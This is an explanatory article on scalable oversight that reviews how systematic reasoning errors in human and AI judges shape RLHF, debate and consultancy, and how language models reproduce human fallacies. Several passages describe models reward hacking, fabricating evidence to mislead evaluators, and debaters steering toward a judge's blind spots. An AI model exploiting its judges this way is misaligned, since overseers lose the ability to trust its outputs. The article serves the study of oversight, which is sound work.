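# Systematic reasoning errors and the reliability of AI oversight judgments

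## What is scalable oversight, and why do systematic errors threaten it?

Scalable oversight is a set of methods that let a weaker judge supervise AI systems whose work the judge could not reliably evaluate alone. The judge is the person or AI model whose verdict on a system's output leads developers to accept, reject or train on that output. For example, a judge could be a programmer who checks whether an AI-written function is correct, or a language model that scores another model's essays.

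A judge's mistakes are more dangerous when they recur on the same kind of question, because repeating the judgment does not remove them and a system in training can learn which questions produce them. Mistakes that vary randomly from one judgment to the next do limited harm, since they average out over enough judgments.

### How verdicts become training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to score every output during training. They then adjust the first model step by step so that its outputs receive higher predicted ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a field of "post-training" methods developed around this method.

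In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge takes the place of the human rater, and its verdict on a model's output serves as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of model to judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the system it scores. Human feedback is still in use. According to Lambert's course slides, academic work finds that AI-generated preferences perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

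People also judge AI systems outside the rating step. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgments from choosing training data to auditing and monitoring finished systems. They identify five bottlenecks, including biased judgment, limited attention and too little expertise to verify an answer. These bottlenecks need different remedies. Hiring an expert helps with missing expertise, but the expert may have the same biases.

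### When the judge falls behind

A verdict is useful for training only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. Their ratings still go into training, but they carry less information about whether the code works and more about how it looks.

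To measure how often a judge is wrong, researchers need ground truth, the known correct answers to compare with its verdicts. For a program, ground truth might be the result of a thorough set of tests. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,957 items with reliable answers from tasks that resemble real oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Committees of three human raters got 62.5% of them right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The scores are low partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. The results show that hard oversight questions are easy to find, but not how common they are in practice.

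Some tasks lack a clear criterion of success, and human judgment on them may be systematically wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these fuzzy tasks. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Reasonable experts disagree about this, and nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

Scalable oversight tries to replace a judgment that is too hard with easier ones, and several proposals do this by breaking a question into parts that a person can check. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. For example, if a traveller is choosing where to go on holiday, one system might argue for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second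 replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The traveller, acting as judge, can then decide by following the exchange, without having known about passport services beforehand.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer. Here the experimenter tells the system to argue for Bali, whether or not Bali is the better choice, and the traveller questions it and decides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a standard set-up in which the assigned answer is correct half the time. In open consultancy, the system itself chooses Bali and then argues for it. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person typically reviews one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

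A judge's accuracy means different things in the two versions of consultancy. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50% when the experimenter assigns correct and incorrect answers equally often. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, the same judge scores as well as the consultant, so 90% if the consultant is right nine times in ten. A judge can therefore score highly in open consultancy without being able to notice errors, so it helps to look separately at the cases where the consultant chose wrongly, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) does.

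### Random and systematic errors

All these methods end with a judge's decision, so the kind of mistakes the judge makes matters. Averaging repeated judgments reduces random errors, which vary from one judgment to the next, but it does not remove systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of question.

Take nine judges who each give the wrong verdict on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of the nine happen to err on the same question:

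$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{9-k}\approx 0.0009$$

If nine judges each err independently on 10% of questions, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.09% of questions, or roughly one in 1,100. If all nine err on the same 10% of questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the eight extra judges don't reduce the error rate at all. Real panels fall somewhere in between, depending on how correlated their errors are.

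Identical errors are also harder to detect than independent ones. Independent judges disagree fairly often, which signals uncertainty, but judges with identical errors never disagree. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust them more, and without ground truth, could not discover the problem from their votes.

Systematic errors of this kind are fairly common. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language model output relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations. Many such evaluators would tend to accept a long, formal wrong answer with many citations, and the same evaluator would probably accept it again on a second review.

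### What optimisation adds

So far the questions have arrived by chance. Training changes that, because it searches for outputs the judge will reward.

Suppose a question has 20 possible wrong answers, and each has an independent 10% chance of being one that fools the judge. A system that picked one of them blindly would get it past the judge one time in ten. A system that searches all 20 fails only if none of them works, so the chance that it finds at least one is

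$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

or about 88%. The judge is no worse than before. Its error rate on a wrong answer drawn at random is still 10%, but the system no longer draws at random.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The chances are independent across answers. If the 20 answers stood or fell together, the figure would drop back to 10%.
- The judge's verdict on any given answer stays the same each time. If the judge tossed a fresh mental coin on every reading, an answer that passed once would have only a 10% chance of passing again, and the system would have found nothing it could rely on.
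- The system can find out which answers pass. Training provides this, since the reward reveals the verdict.

The 88% is the chance that an effective wrong answer exists within reach of the search, not how often a trained system will give one. If a right answer earns the same reward and is easier to find, training may well settle on it. The risk is greater when a persuasive wrong answer is much easier to find than the right one.

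If nine judges have the same blind spots, a system that can try 20 wrong answers still has an 88% chance of finding one that wins the vote. If each judge has fixed but independent blind spots, the chance falls to about 1.8%. This protection weakens as the system tries more answers. With 1,000 wrong answers to try, its chance against the independent judges rises to about 59%.

Reward hacking means getting a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a systematic error of the judge, as when a system settles on a wrong answer that fools the judge. Reward hacking can also happen without a judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists older cases, such as a game-playing boat that went in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly for points.

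None of this requires an intent to deceive. Training penalises the mistakes a reviewer catches, but not the ones the reviewer misses, and it can even reward those. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Averaging repeated judgments does not help much either. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their AI judge on each output, but when they trained a model without debate, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

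### An early experiment on people, and what was wrong with it

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce this effect with human judges even when no one intended to build a misleading model. They used two tasks with ground truth. In the first, a small Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a reading-comprehension question from QuALITY and argued for it. The passages were around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The second task used programming problems from APPS, which had an average of 34 tests each.

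For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on arguments of this sort and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests. This was close to how their evaluators checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

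The researchers then had 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork judge answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code. The most telling measure is the false-positive rate, which is how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

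| Task and training reward | False-positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rises are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so carelessness does not explain the rises. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

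Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to be right, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

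Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return. The original effect therefore seems to have been fragile, and it depended on more than the missing text.

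The rebuttal covers only one of the three settings and does not include a rerun of the human study. The critics found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off at the end, but they did not retrain that model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators short of time cannot check a long text either.

That defence has some merit, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study shows that a model trained against a badly informed scorer can also become more misleading to people. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in a competently built RLHF pipeline, and the effect sizes in the table should not be assumed to apply there. The critics themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and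 say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

### Why debate depends on the judge

Debate might help judges avoid systematic errors, since an opponent has every reason to point out a persuasive falsehood. It relies on the hope that the argument most convincing to the judge will also be the true and useful one. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that whether debate works depends on facts about human judgment that nobody had established.

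They described two judges. The first has biases but adjusts when someone points them out, or can check a fact but does not know where to look. An honest debater can help this judge reach answers the judge could not have reached alone. The second has strong confirmation bias, accepts misleading evidence that fits an existing view and will not listen to counterarguments. With this judge, a debater's best strategy is to exploit the bias, and debate makes the outcome worse.

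Debate would then improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and degrade those of judges below it. Irving and Askell called this an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people are on. The region between the two groups might be very wide, or the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The analysis in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) supports the concern that debate can make verdicts worse. When a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

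Measuring whether the right side wins a debate is hard, because debate is meant for questions without ground truth. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. People could also play the debaters, so the research would not have to wait for better AI. But they would have to be good at winning debates, because an honest debater's victory over an unpractised liar would be little evidence that honesty can beat a system trained over many rounds to win.

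They had tried a few informal debates of this kind on theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. In one, a layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding. They fixed the problem in the next debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

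## Why do people and AI models that reason well make predictable mistakes?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have collected simple questions that most people get wrong in the same way, including people who reason well about nearly everything else. Researchers now ask language models many of these questions. A system in training can learn to exploit errors this predictable.

### Four errors that recur in people

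Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. In one version, four cards show 7, 8, D and d, and each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. Most choose 7 and D. The right answer is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter breaks the rule, and D can't break it whatever number is on its back. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which fewer than 10% of people answered correctly. Mathematical training helps, but *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians scored below 50%.

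People do much better when the rule is about how people should behave. If the rule is that nurses must wear gloves around spilled blood, people more readily check the nurse without gloves, though the logic is the same as before. So most people can look for a violation, but they tend not to when the rule is about arbitrary letters and numbers.

Belief bias affects how people judge syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, someone might conclude that some students write essays because all students read and some readers write essays. The conclusion is plausible but does not follow, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. When "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", people are much less likely to accept the argument, although its form is the same. In a classic experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, described by Lampinen and colleagues,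 participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but less often. A judge with this bias is most likely to accept a flawed argument when its conclusion sounds right, and others have little reason to recheck the judgment in such cases.

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. There is no natural error rate here, because no single estimate shows that the wheel influenced it. Researchers instead divide the difference between the estimates by the difference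 between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{45-25}{65-10}\approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates moved as far as the wheel's number did. The effect persists even when experimenters warn people about it, according to the reviews cited in *CogBias* (2026).

The fourth error is less well known but may be the most useful for understanding the others. Suppose that either John speaks English and Mary speaks French, or else Bill speaks German. Suppose also that John speaks English. Does it follow that Mary speaks French? Between 80% and 85% of people say yes to problems of this form, according to *Alternatives and attention in language and reasoning*. But it doesn't follow, because both premises are also true if John speaks English, Bill speaks German, and Mary speaks no French. Psychologists call this error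 an illusory inference from disjunction (an "or" statement).

### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed many errors of judgment to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarises dual-process accounts, which trace biases such as anchoring to fast, associative thinking that slower deliberation can override. Lampinen and colleagues found some support for this, as participants who took longer over the selection task did somewhat better. But the difference was mostly on realistic rules, and if deliberation overrides bias, it should have helped at least as much on abstract ones.

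The heuristic behind a mistake is also easy to misidentify. Wason thought that people chose 7 and D because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that fit a rule. Later researchers tested this by changing the rule to say that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter on the other side. Now D could expose a violation, so someone looking for confirmation should avoid it. People still tended to choose 7 and D. They seem to pick whatever the rule mentions and overlook the "not", a tendency called matching bias. Telling them to look for counterexamples would therefore target a confirmation bias they may not have.

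Philip Johnson-Laird's mental model theory attributes these mistakes to what people leave out. People picture the possibilities in which the premises hold, but according to *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* (2009), these pictures represent what is true and not what is false. In the language problem, one picture contains John speaking English and Mary speaking French, and the other contains only Bill speaking German. When people are told that John speaks English, they find him in the first picture and conclude that Mary speaks French.

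Other researchers start from limited computation. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites one such theory, the Bayesian sampler. On this account, a person estimates a probability by imagining a few cases and then shifts the result towards the middle, because a small sample is weak evidence. If the underlying probability is $p$, the number of imagined cases is $N$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift, the average estimate is

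$$\frac{Np+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, suppose a woman has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a bank teller who climbs. With $\beta=1$ and ten imagined cases, the average estimate for "bank teller" is 12.5%. If the combination is harder to imagine and people imagine only five cases, its average estimate is about 17.1%. Averaging many such estimates would not remove the error, because these figures are already averages. In a comparison that Jhang cites, 58.5% of human probability judgments contained this error.

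A final group of researchers doubts that many of these responses are mistakes. If someone offers you $50 for mowing the lawn, you will assume that you get nothing for leaving it unmown. That doesn't strictly follow, but anyone who didn't assume it would have misunderstood the offer. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish interpreted conditionals this way. Errors also depend on how a problem is presented. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. They do better when the same information is given as counts. Of 10,000 people, 90 who are ill and 990 who are healthy test positive, so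 the chance is 90 in 1,080, or about 8%.

This defence only partly works. In the selection task, a person might read the rule as running both ways, so that uppercase letters also require odd numbers. That would justify turning over D, but it would also require turning over d, which most people leave alone. The defence is stronger for the language problem. In conversation, "A and B, or else C" often suggests that if C is true, A and B are both false. On that reading, the fact that John speaks English rules out the option with Bill, so it does follow that Mary speaks French. Belief bias is reasonable when the only question is whether a conclusion is true and the listener already has good evidence about it. It is much less reasonable for a judge who relies on the argument because the answer is hard to check in any other way.

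### How the erotetic theory explains success and failure together

*The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013) proposes a single mechanism to explain both why people fall for illusory inferences and how the same people can do science. According to the theory, people treat what they hear as questions and answers ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). They want the question settled, so they take new information as the strongest answer it could be.

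A card problem in Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, shows how this goes wrong. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people think so. According to the theory, they reach that answer in three steps:

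1. They hear the "either … or" sentence as a question about which situation they are in, and hold two alternatives in mind: Mary's ace with another player's king, and John's queen with another player's jack.
2. They take "Sally has a king" as an answer. It matches the alternative that mentions a king and nothing in the other one, so they drop the other one.
3. They read off the alternative that is left, which says that Mary has an ace.

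The mistake is in the second step. Sally's king is consistent with the situation with Mary's ace, but it does not rule out the situation with John's queen. If John has a queen, Peter has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace, both statements are true and the conclusion is false. This is so even if "either … or" means that exactly one of the two situations holds, because only the one with John's queen does.

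The reasoner could have avoided the mistake by asking, before hearing about Sally, whether anyone has a king in the situation with John's queen. That question splits the situation in two:

| Alternative | Fits Sally having a king? | Does Mary have an ace? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary has an ace, another player has a king | Yes | Yes |
| John has a queen, another player has a jack, someone has a king | Yes | Unknown |
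| John has a queen, another player has a jack, nobody has a king | No | Unknown |

Knowing that Sally has a king now rules out only the last row. Mary has an ace in one of the remaining rows but may not have one in the other, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that she has an ace.

The same process also produces correct answers. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives the example of a hand of cards in which any ace comes with a king. The alternatives are a hand with an ace and a king, and a hand without an ace. On learning that there is an ace, the reasoner keeps the first alternative and concludes that there is a king. This conclusion is correct, and asking further questions would not change it. Good and bad inferences can therefore feel the same to the reasoner, which would help explain why a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judge has made this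 kind of mistake.

The theory also predicts when people will make these errors. If they are looking for an answer to a question, they should make fewer errors when the simple fact comes before the "or" sentence, because there is no question yet for it to answer. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica cite experiments in which people did fall for the fallacy less often in that order. This is hard to explain if people merely read "or" in a strong conversational sense, since that reading should be available in either order. The experiments in *Illusory inferences* extended the finding from "or" to "some", which also leaves open which of several possibilities holds. The theory had predicted these fallacies, but mental model theory had not.

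The two theories are nonetheless closely related. Koralus and Mascarenhas kept the idea that people represent possibilities incompletely, and added the idea that people reason to answer questions, along with formal rules that a computer can apply. Their theory's predictions depend on which terms a reasoner treats as "at issue", such as kings in the card problem, but it still has no general method for identifying those terms from ordinary language.

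### What the convergence theorem assumes

Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that people could, in principle, reason correctly using this same process if they asked enough questions. Their proof covered reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and some uses of "if". A reasoner who asks a certain type of question as each premise comes in can avoid every invalid inference and, with idealised memory and time, reach every valid one. In a 2022 book, Koralus extended the result to probability and decision-making.

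The later version relies on a condition called erotetic equilibrium. A conclusion is in equilibrium if the reasoner could still reach it no matter what further questions came up. The conclusion "Mary has an ace" is not in equilibrium, because a question about kings overturns it. According to the theorem, conclusions in equilibrium meet the usual standards of logic, probability and rational choice.

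Reaching equilibrium can require a reasoner to consider a very large number of alternatives. Each yes-or-no question can split every alternative in two, so a reasoner who starts with two alternatives and raises ten questions may have to track up to 2,048. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica accept that equilibrium often takes too much effort to reach. Dropping alternatives early makes ordinary reasoning manageable, and most of the time it does no harm.

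The theorem does not establish how many questions are enough, or that each extra one brings the reasoner closer to the truth. For example, asking whether anyone has a spade would not help with the card problem. The theorem also takes the premises as given, so a judge who accepts a fabricated quotation can reason from it without error and still reach a false verdict. And it gives no assurance to a judge who considers only the questions that a persuasive AI system chose to raise. Only experiments can settle how much a few follow-up questions help in practice.

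### Do language models make the same mistakes?

There are two reasons to expect AI models to make the same reasoning mistakes as people. First, models learn from text that people wrote, which includes fallacies. Second, if the same process produces both good and bad reasoning, as Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue, a model could pick up the fallacies even from text in which people mostly reason well.

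In an early study, Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, new versions of the selection task and new syllogisms. Both groups were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, and both tended to do better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Researchers call this influence of subject matter on logic a content effect. The syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), PaLM 2 models repeated many human errors, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to certain fallacies. In other tests, summarised in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026), models made conversion errors, such as treating "all A are B" as if it meant "all B are A".

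Koralus and Wang-Maścianica then tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems from Koralus's book. GPT-3 produced the fallacy that the theory predicts on 18% of them, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, 64% against 56%, although that difference could easily be due to chance. These results are only suggestive, because the set of problems was small and the models all came from one company.

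Richardson and colleagues built a much larger test using PyETR, a program that computes the erotetic theory's predictions, to generate problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They discarded 17 faulty problems and gave the remaining 383 to 38 models, ranging from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To stop models from relying on what they already knew, the researchers set the problems in 12 invented scenarios. In one, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust has one strange property and vital mercury has another, or the two substances have a different pair of properties. The alchemist then learns one more fact about the dust and asks what, if anything, follows.

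Another model translated each answer into formal notation without seeing the premises, and a logic program checked whether it followed from them. If it did not, and PyETR had predicted that answer, the researchers counted it as a human-like fallacy. For each model they calculated

$$\text{fallacy share}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The share tended to be higher in models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The rank correlation was $\rho=0.360$ ($p=0.0265$), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy had essentially no correlation with rating ($r=0.004$). Models were right 40.6% of the time on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%.

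Both results can hold. For example, two models might each get 200 problems wrong, with predicted fallacies making up 30 of the weaker model's errors and 60 of the stronger model's. The fallacy share would then double from 15% to 30% with no change in accuracy. The real relationship was much looser than this, and the researchers found no significant link between a model's rating and its total number of fallacies. The finding concerns the mix of errors and does not show that better models reason worse.

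The researchers also reversed the order of the premises, which makes no difference to the logic. This corrected 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, so these percentages are less informative than the statistical comparison of the two orders, which showed a significant effect in 27 of the 38 models. This is probably the study's best evidence that the models' errors resemble people's, because sensitivity to premise order is a specific and rather odd feature of human reasoning.

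Even so, the study has important limits. It is correlational, and stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways, including how developers trained them on human feedback. The researchers did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" means that the theory predicts the error. They also capped reasoning models at 2,400 tokens of thinking, which is very little for a problem with many alternatives to track. The models date from early 2025 or before, and no rerun on models released in 2026 seems to have been published. It is therefore unclear whether the pattern holds in systems that are far more capable and can think for much longer.

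### What tests from 2026 add

Researchers have repeated several of the older tests on newer models, and the results vary a lot by task. Abe and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 160 versions of the selection task, half with rules about conduct and half with arbitrary rules. These are some of the scores without worked examples or special prompting:

| Model | Rules about conduct | Arbitrary rules |
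|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

All of these models far exceeded the usual human score on arbitrary rules, but familiar content still affected their reasoning, as it does people's. Some also made the same kind of errors as people. With rules about conduct, gpt-oss-20b seemed to show matching bias. It picked the card that could expose a violation 92.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on the card, and 47.5% of the time when it did not. The largest reasoning models made too few errors on those rules to show this pattern.

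Belief bias persists in smaller models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work that traced the internal components a model uses for syllogisms and found that the model had learned a content-independent way of reasoning, but that this was entangled with its knowledge of the world. Reasoning step by step does not reliably separate the two. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model worked through an invalid syllogism step by step and still called it valid, confusing the fact that birds are not cows with a logical proof of it.

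A 2026 research competition made resistance to this bias part of the score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its organisers used the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{content effect})}$$

If believability doesn't affect a system's answers, its content effect is zero and its score equals its accuracy. The score falls below accuracy when a system gets many answers right because the true conclusions happen to be the valid ones.

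AI models' errors with probabilities have shrunk. GPT-4 neglected base rates and committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as people did, according to a study that *CogBias* cites. In the comparison that gave 58.5% for people, GPT-5's figure was 18.8%. Jhang tested even newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on disease-test problems like the one above, and their answers were very close to correct. Qwen3 8B, a small model, also came very close when the problem set out the numbers clearly, but it was off by an average of 30 percentage points in a separate pilot that embedded the numbers in a story. The pilot had only four such problems, but it suggests that a model can do the arithmetic and still fail to recognise where it applies.

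The evidence on anchoring is harder to reconcile. Jhang showed models a random number before asking for a factual quantity and calculated an anchoring index on a logarithmic scale. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but about 0.95 for Qwen3 8B, which nearly copied the anchor. Kraishan, by contrast, found anchoring in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies tested different models, but the difference in their questions may matter more. GPT-6.1 Sol could already recall many of the facts in Jhang's test, so it had no reason to move those answers toward the anchor. Kraishan used managerial decisions with no answer to look up. If this explains the difference, anchoring will be weakest on questions where a judge can recall the answer and strongest on tasks without clear answers, where oversight most depends on judgment.

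Kraishan also tested the dual-process prediction that more deliberation should reduce bias. Across 12,350 responses to 30 short scenarios, none of the four reasoning models became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without extended thinking. However, the amounts of thinking were small. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens whatever limit Kraishan requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 620 at most. The study is good evidence that a little extra thinking does not fix these biases, but it provides almost no evidence about models that deliberate for tens of thousands of tokens.

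### Mistakes that people and models do not share

Some of the models' errors in Kraishan's study went in the opposite direction from people's. People tend to choose the safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. All seven models shifted the other way, by an average of about a third of the answer scale. They also tended to go against the human pattern on loss aversion and two other biases, but those results are less certain because each bias was tested with only five scenarios. A reviewer who checked only for the human version of the framing effect would conclude that the models were unbiased, even though the wording of the question was changing their answers.

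Models can also be too literal. Morosi and colleagues gave 25 models the same conditionals as their human participants. In one, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People typically infer that Paul did not get the money. Another says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and people understand that the pizza is there either way. Some models followed the logician's definition of "if" perfectly and missed both inferences, while others applied one reading to every sentence. Neither training type nor architecture predicted which models did better. A judge that reads too literally could reject a sound answer because one step relies on what any reader would understand, or accept an answer that is literally true but misleading.

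Deeply nested sentences cause a different problem. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six levels of nesting. Each sentence had a counterpart with the same grammar but an absurd meaning, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Without extended thinking, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. As the nesting deepened, they also did increasingly better on the plausible sentences than on the absurd ones, which suggests that they were relying on what usually happens in the world. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the median gap across nesting levels and question types was 26.8 percentage points. People showed no such steady trend, but only 24 volunteers took part, and each saw a single sentence.

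People can be more lenient towards a logical fallacy when they believe that a human wrote it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated comments, some of which contained a fallacy. When a comment had no label, a fallacy lowered its average rating by 1.47 points, so people could evidently spot the fallacies. The penalty was 1.28 points when the comment was labelled as written by AI, but only 0.42 when it was labelled as written by a human. Under the human label, three AI models penalised fallacies more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Flash took off 1.26 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took off 0.78 and GPT-5.2 took off 0.67.

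## When does a structured check correct a predictable mistake?

People can often spot a fallacy and still let it pass, as raters did when they believed a person had written the comment. Such judges may need something to make them use that ability. A structured check is a fixed step, such as arguing the opposite case before deciding, added to a judgment to interrupt a known kind of mistake. Psychologists, hospitals, intelligence agencies and forensic laboratories have tried many of these checks, with results ranging from no improvement to large improvements.

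A structured check tends to work when it interrupts the step that causes the error, when the judge knows enough to use it, and when the judge actually carries it out. This explanation fits much of this variation, though each condition has some exceptions.

### Asking about the alternative that got dropped

In the card problem about Mary's ace, people made a mistake because they dropped a possibility too early, and a question about kings would have stopped them from dropping it. Koralus and Mascarenhas proposed asking a yes-or-no question of this kind about every new fact before taking it in.

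Mascarenhas (2021), in *Reasoning with alternatives as a confirmation-theoretic process*, sketches the proof that this always works. Once every possibility contains either the new fact or its denial, the reasoner can only drop possibilities that contradict the fact, which is a sound step. But if the question comes after the reasoner has already dropped a possibility, it splits only the remaining ones, and the mistake remains unless the reasoner returns to the original statement.

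That result is a theorem, and the experiments in *Illusory inferences* tested a simpler question, whether the order of the premises affects the error. One group of 120 people saw card problems in the usual order, and another 120 saw the same problems with the simple fact first. In the usual order, 90–94% drew the predicted wrong conclusion, depending on the problem. With the order reversed, 81–84% still did. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that some people mentally put the premises back in the usual order.

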